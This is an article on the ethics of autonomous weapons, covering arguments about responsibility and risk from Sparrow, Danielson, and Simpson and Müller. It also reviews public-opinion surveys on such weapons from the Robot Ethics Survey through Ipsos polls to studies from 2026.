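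Many participants went further than Sparrow. He is concerned with machines that can form and revise some of their own aims, and he thinks that existing autonomous weapons resemble other long-range weapons that may go astray. Someone who believes that a human should make every life-and-death decision would reject a simpler machine too, even if a general had agreed to answer for everything it did. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. This might satisfy participants who worried that nobody would be accountable, but not those who wanted a human to decide.

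The principle of human responsibility is supposed to keep autonomous machines out of use. Danielson worries that if they come into use anyway, people who still feel that some human must be responsible may blame the victims. He calls this effect "perverse" and does not think the blame would be justified.

This doesn't refute Sparrow, who asks whom people could justly hold responsible. If deploying the machines led people to blame innocent victims, that would be another injustice, and so another reason to follow his advice. Danielson's worry is a better objection to relying on the public's demand for accountability after deployment, because people can satisfy that demand by blaming the wrong person.

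Even as a prediction, it rests on limited evidence. Danielson's experiments were about trains and cars, and nobody in them assigned blame for a death caused by a weapon. When Moshkina and Arkin asked about an autonomous military robot's lethal mistake, most people blamed senior military authorities and the designer. Danielson also does not report whether the people who wanted human responsibility for weapons tended to blame the victims on the track. The volunteers in the first survey answered both questions, so comparing their answers would have directly tested his idea that one intuition lies behind both views.

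### Risk instead of responsibility

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, think Sparrow asked the wrong question. They accept that nobody may be fully responsible when children commit an unforeseeable murder. But when an armed group abducts children and sends them out to kill, its leaders are plainly responsible, and the children's immaturity does not excuse the adults. By the same reasoning, a machine's partial autonomy does not excuse the people who build it and send it to war.

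There can still be deaths for which nobody deserves blame. Simpson and Müller compare robots with bridges. An engineer must build a bridge to a required standard, an inspector must check it, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If one of them fails to do so and the bridge collapses, that person is to blame. But if a rainstorm expected once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge, the deaths may be nobody's fault, since making every bridge strong enough to survive one would waste resources. Similarly, a well-regulated weapon could kill some civilians without anybody being to blame. The question is then whether it is fair to expose civilians to that risk.

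It may seem unfair for one country to protect its soldiers by sending robots that endanger another country's civilians. Simpson and Müller reply with examples about a population of 20 million people.

| | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Some people's risk rises | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
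| Nobody's risk rises | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

An intervention that saves 29 lives is still objectionable if a million people face five times their original risk for the benefit of others. When nobody's risk rises, everyone is safer, though some benefit more than others. Simpson and Müller, whose slogan is "Regulate; don't ban," argue that robots can be fair in this way if they meet two conditions. The robots must pose less risk to civilians than an all-human army would, and that risk must be as low as the technology allows. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and governments would also have to test and license the weapons.

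This approach takes the participants' distrust of the technology seriously, because autonomous weapons fail the test if they kill more civilians than human soldiers do. The approach offers less to people who insist that a human must decide. Simpson and Müller expect the horror of being killed by a robot to fade as robots become familiar, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. Their prediction is about attitudes, and people could get used to a practice that is still wrong.

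The comparison with a human army also assumes that the war would have happened anyway. If robots make a government more willing to fight, some civilians will face a war they would otherwise have avoided, and their risk should be compared with the risk in peacetime. Robots could then be safer than soldiers in every battle and still increase the risk to civilians. Simpson and Müller mention the danger of more frequent wars as a serious objection, but they treat it separately from their two conditions.

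## Criticism of the survey and later polls on autonomous weapons

Public opinion matters in the debate over autonomous weapons partly because of the Martens Clause in the law of war. Under the clause, "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience" still protect people in cases that existing law does not cover. Legal scholars disagree about how to apply it. In 2012 Human Rights Watch cited the clause in its case for a treaty banning autonomous weapons. The political scientist Charli Carpenter took no position on the clause's value, but argued in an article for Good Authority that anyone who appeals to the public conscience should measure it.

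Carpenter also thinks the clause concerns what people believe is right, which may differ from what they would accept because it is useful. On that reading, a poll has to collect reasons as well as answers, as N-Reasons had done since 2009.

### Asking about a weapon and asking about its use

In 2016, Millar and Moon reviewed the main surveys on armed drones and autonomous weapons, including the Robot Ethics Survey, in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*. Moon was the lead author of the paper that reported that survey's detailed results, so the review is partly self-criticism. Everyone answered the question about remote-controlled Predators first, which may have affected their answers about autonomous ones. The text for the first question included the points that Predators can do reconnaissance without endangering pilots and that American forces used them in Afghanistan.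 The text for the second question included nothing similar, but participants probably still had the same war in mind.

The remark about pilots presumably made the remote-controlled Predator look better, yet 53% still opposed arming it. The remark is a bigger problem for the comparison between the two weapons, since the friendlier description of the remote-controlled Predator may explain some of the 26-point gap in support. Millar and Moon call the description of the autonomous Predator neutral, which seems too generous, since it quoted Lin and colleagues' view that the technology to build such robots responsibly was "near but not quite in hand." Some participants who voted No because they distrusted the technology may have been repeating what they had just read.

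Millar and Moon still see value in the written reasons. These show, as percentages alone would not, that people who had supported the remote-controlled Predator on practical grounds often rejected the autonomous one on principle.

Millar and Moon's main advice to pollsters is to ask about a technology rather than one use of it. "Should your government develop and use autonomous weapon systems?" asks about the technology. Adding "to guard against terrorism" makes it a question about a use, which people can answer based only on their wish to stop terrorism. They could approve of using "phased cyclotrons" against terrorists without knowing what a phased cyclotron is. In 2012 a Washington Post–ABC News poll asked about drone strikes on terrorist suspects, and the newspaper headlined the result "The American Public Loves Drones." Millar and Moon think the respondents may have approved only of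 getting rid of terrorist suspects.

When asked only about the technology, people who know little about autonomous weapons may picture the Terminator. Pollsters can describe the technology first, but a description can easily favor one answer, as the Predator texts show.

### From written reasons to an international poll

The survey directly influenced a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative, a volunteer think tank at the University of British Columbia that Moon co-founded. The initiative's *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) gives answers from 1,002 people in 54 countries, who could take the poll in 14 languages. The largest groups came from the United States (203), Canada (167) and South Korea (100). Anyone could take part online, and the initiative acknowledged in its *2015 Report* that it had not collected representative numbers from every country.

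In two questions, participants chose the main reason to support autonomous weapons and the main reason to reject them. The initiative based the options on the most common reasons in Moon and colleagues' paper. The reasons for support included lower costs, protecting soldiers from physical or psychological harm, and useful civilian technology. The reasons for rejection included that humans should make life-and-death decisions, that responsibility would be unclear, and that the technology would be unreliable.

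The participants mostly opposed autonomous weapons:

- 71% would rather their own country fought with remote-controlled weapons than autonomous ones.
- 60% would rather be attacked by remote-controlled weapons.
- 67% said that all types of autonomous weapon should be banned.
- 56% said that nobody should develop or use them.

The 67% is probably somewhat inflated, because the initiative began the question by supposing that some types were going to be banned and then asked which ones. The initiative also reported that 85% opposed using the weapons for offense, but it didn't ask about this directly. The 85% appears to combine the 56% with the nearly 30% who chose either "defense purposes only" or developing the weapons without ever using them. N-Reasons offered neither of these middle positions, which may be partly why 81% of its participants voted No.

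The initiative randomized the order of the two questions comparing the weapons, which avoided one of the faults in the robot survey. But participants could no longer read and vote on one another's arguments. Millar and Moon explain that open answers were impractical in so many languages. They also concede that the lists of reasons may have influenced the answers to the last question, on whether to develop the weapons at all.

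### How firm is the opposition?

In *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons*, Carpenter (2013) had already put the question to a US sample of 1,000 people, which the polling company YouGov matched to the population. Of these, 55% opposed the trend toward completely autonomous weapons in war, 26% favored it and 18% were unsure. Half read about "lethal robots" and "killer robots," and the other half read more neutral terms. According to Millar and Moon, the wording made no difference to the results.

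Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. In *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), a post on the politics blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter reports that many unsure respondents leaned toward caution. When about half of the explanations had been coded, the most common reason for support was protecting American troops. Yet military personnel, veterans and their families opposed the weapons more strongly than the general public, and active-duty troops opposed them most.

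The political scientist Michael Horowitz then tested whether this opposition depended on context. Some participants answered a basic question like Carpenter's, and 48% were against developing the weapons, 38% in favor and 15% unsure. Others were told whether the United States would use the weapons to protect its forces or to attack, and whether they would be more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concludes in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that it is therefore too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience.

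Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that Horowitz had tested only considerations in the weapons' favor. No respondent read about a robot that malfunctioned or killed civilians. Horowitz replied that the basic question had already shown opposition, so the useful test was whether favorable information would weaken it. This is a fair defense of the experiment, which shows that people can be persuaded in the weapons' favor. But the experiment doesn't show how they would answer after hearing both sides, which a real debate would presumably include.

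Horowitz also pointed out that someone who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too, so a single question cannot isolate the objection to autonomy. The robot survey handles this problem better than Carpenter's because its participants judged both kinds of Predator. More participants rejected the autonomous one, which general opposition to weapons cannot easily explain, although differences in how the two were described may account for some of the gap.

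### International polls and the UN talks

The polling company Ipsos asked 18,795 people in 26 countries about autonomous weapons in December 2018. Its report, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries*, shows large differences between countries. In India 50% supported using autonomous weapons in war and 37% were opposed, while in Israel 41% were in favor and 41% opposed. In the United States 52% were opposed and 24% in favor, close to what Carpenter had found five years earlier.

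The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned another Ipsos poll in December 2020, this time in 28 countries. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports that the results were almost the same. The table compares surveys that asked broadly similar questions.

| Survey | Participants | Oppose | Support | Unsure or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues | About 300 volunteers | 81% | 9% | 10% |
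| Carpenter, 2013 | 1,000 Americans | 55% | 26% | 18% |
| Horowitz, basic question | American convenience sample | 48% | 38% | 15% |
| Ipsos, 2018 | 26 countries | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| Human Rights Watch, 2020 poll | 28 countries | 62% | 21% | 17% |

In every survey more people opposed the weapons than supported them, but opposition was about 20 points higher on N-Reasons than in any of the others. The N-Reasons participants had chosen to take a survey on robot ethics, had just considered a remote-controlled weapon and could see other people's arguments. Any of these could have raised the figure, and the later polls cannot separate their effects.

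Opponents gave similar reasons in the 2018 poll and on N-Reasons, however. Amnesty International reports that 66% of opponents in the poll were concerned that machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54% that the weapons would be unaccountable. Human decision-making and accountability were also among the main reasons for No votes on N-Reasons. Amnesty International saw opposition growing, because a poll in January 2017 had found 56% against. But that poll covered only 23 countries, so the change in countries may explain some of the increase.

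Campaigners have taken such findings to governments. The Open Roboethics initiative presented its poll on November 13, 2015, four days after publishing it, at the UN talks in Geneva held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (Robohub, *Open Roboethics initiative delivers statement to the United Nations CCW*, 2015). In 2023 the convention's member states asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement. The group was due to report to a review conference in late 2026. Public opinion enters these discussions mainly through campaigners' polls and the Martens Clause, which delegates and experts were already citing in 2014 and 2015.

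### Principle and practice in 2026

More recent research makes the opposition look less absolute. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 internet users in nine countries between January and March 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region. Participants rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), and how much they agreed with statements about autonomous weapons, also on a seven-point scale. The table gives average ratings for eight of the countries.

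| | Agree that machines should never decide on life and death without human control | Appropriate for AI to identify targets for air strikes | Appropriate for an AI defense system to destroy enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.05 | 4.85 | 4.31 |
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 4.67 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.92 | 4.15 |
| France | 6.12 | 5.03 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 5.04 | 4.65 |
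| Spain | 6.09 | 5.22 | 4.87 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.93 | 4.22 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.38 | 5.06 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in all nine countries, which agrees with the earlier surveys. But its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. Taken literally, the answers imply that many people agreed that machines should never make such decisions and then accepted a machine that makes them.

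Millar and Moon's distinction helps to explain this. The statement in the first column is about the technology, while the last column concerns a particular use that is easy to accept because the system is defensive and destroys only enemy units. Jungherr and colleagues expect principled objections to matter more for an offensive weapon. The survey may also have exaggerated support for the principle, because all three statements used to measure it were critical of autonomous weapons, and respondents tend to agree with the statements they are given.

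People were also more certain about the principle than about the example. In the United States, 928 of 1,000 participants gave an opinion on the principle, but only 779 rated the autonomous system. A person's general belief in the benefits of AI predicted that rating about four times as strongly as principled opposition did. Principled opposition barely predicted ratings of the six uses taken together.

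*Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey 2026) looks more closely at opposition to autonomous weapons in two American surveys. It distinguishes moral convictions from other views, and objections to the weapons themselves from objections to their results. Moral conviction was common, but some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. This fits the mixture of principles and predictions in the N-Reasons answers.

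Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues examined this more directly in *Mind over Metal*, an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what participants read about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to a summary from the Peace Research Center Prague, information about risk had similar effects on support in all four countries, while the type of enemy made no significant difference. Millar and Moon had worried that mentioning terrorists would distort the answers, but it apparently did not in this experiment.

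Chinese participants were the most supportive in this experiment, and China also had the highest average across Jungherr and colleagues' six uses. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, however, 60% of Chinese respondents opposed autonomous weapons, a higher share than in the United States. Opinion may have changed, but the surveys used different questions, so they do not establish a trend.

### What happened to Danielson's method

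Later research on autonomous weapons makes little direct use of Danielson's work. The Open Roboethics initiative and Millar and Moon cite the paper Danielson wrote with Moon and Van der Loos, but Millar and Moon do not cite his own 2011 paper. Horowitz took Carpenter's survey as the starting point. Jungherr and colleagues list four earlier empirical studies of attitudes to autonomous weapons and military AI, beginning with Horowitz's from 2016, and none is Danielson's. He influenced the later polls mostly through the reasons that the Open Roboethics initiative reused.

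Other online platforms also let participants write statements and vote on them. On Polis, the best known, people agree, disagree or pass on one short statement at a time. Polis does not show a running vote count beside the statement, although it can show participants a map of opinion groups. There is good evidence that visible scores influence voters. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor reported in 2013 that giving randomly chosen comments on a news website a single fake positive vote raised their final scores by 25% on average. Other users largely corrected fake negative votes. N-Reasons participants did see the votes, so an early lead could have grown in the same way.
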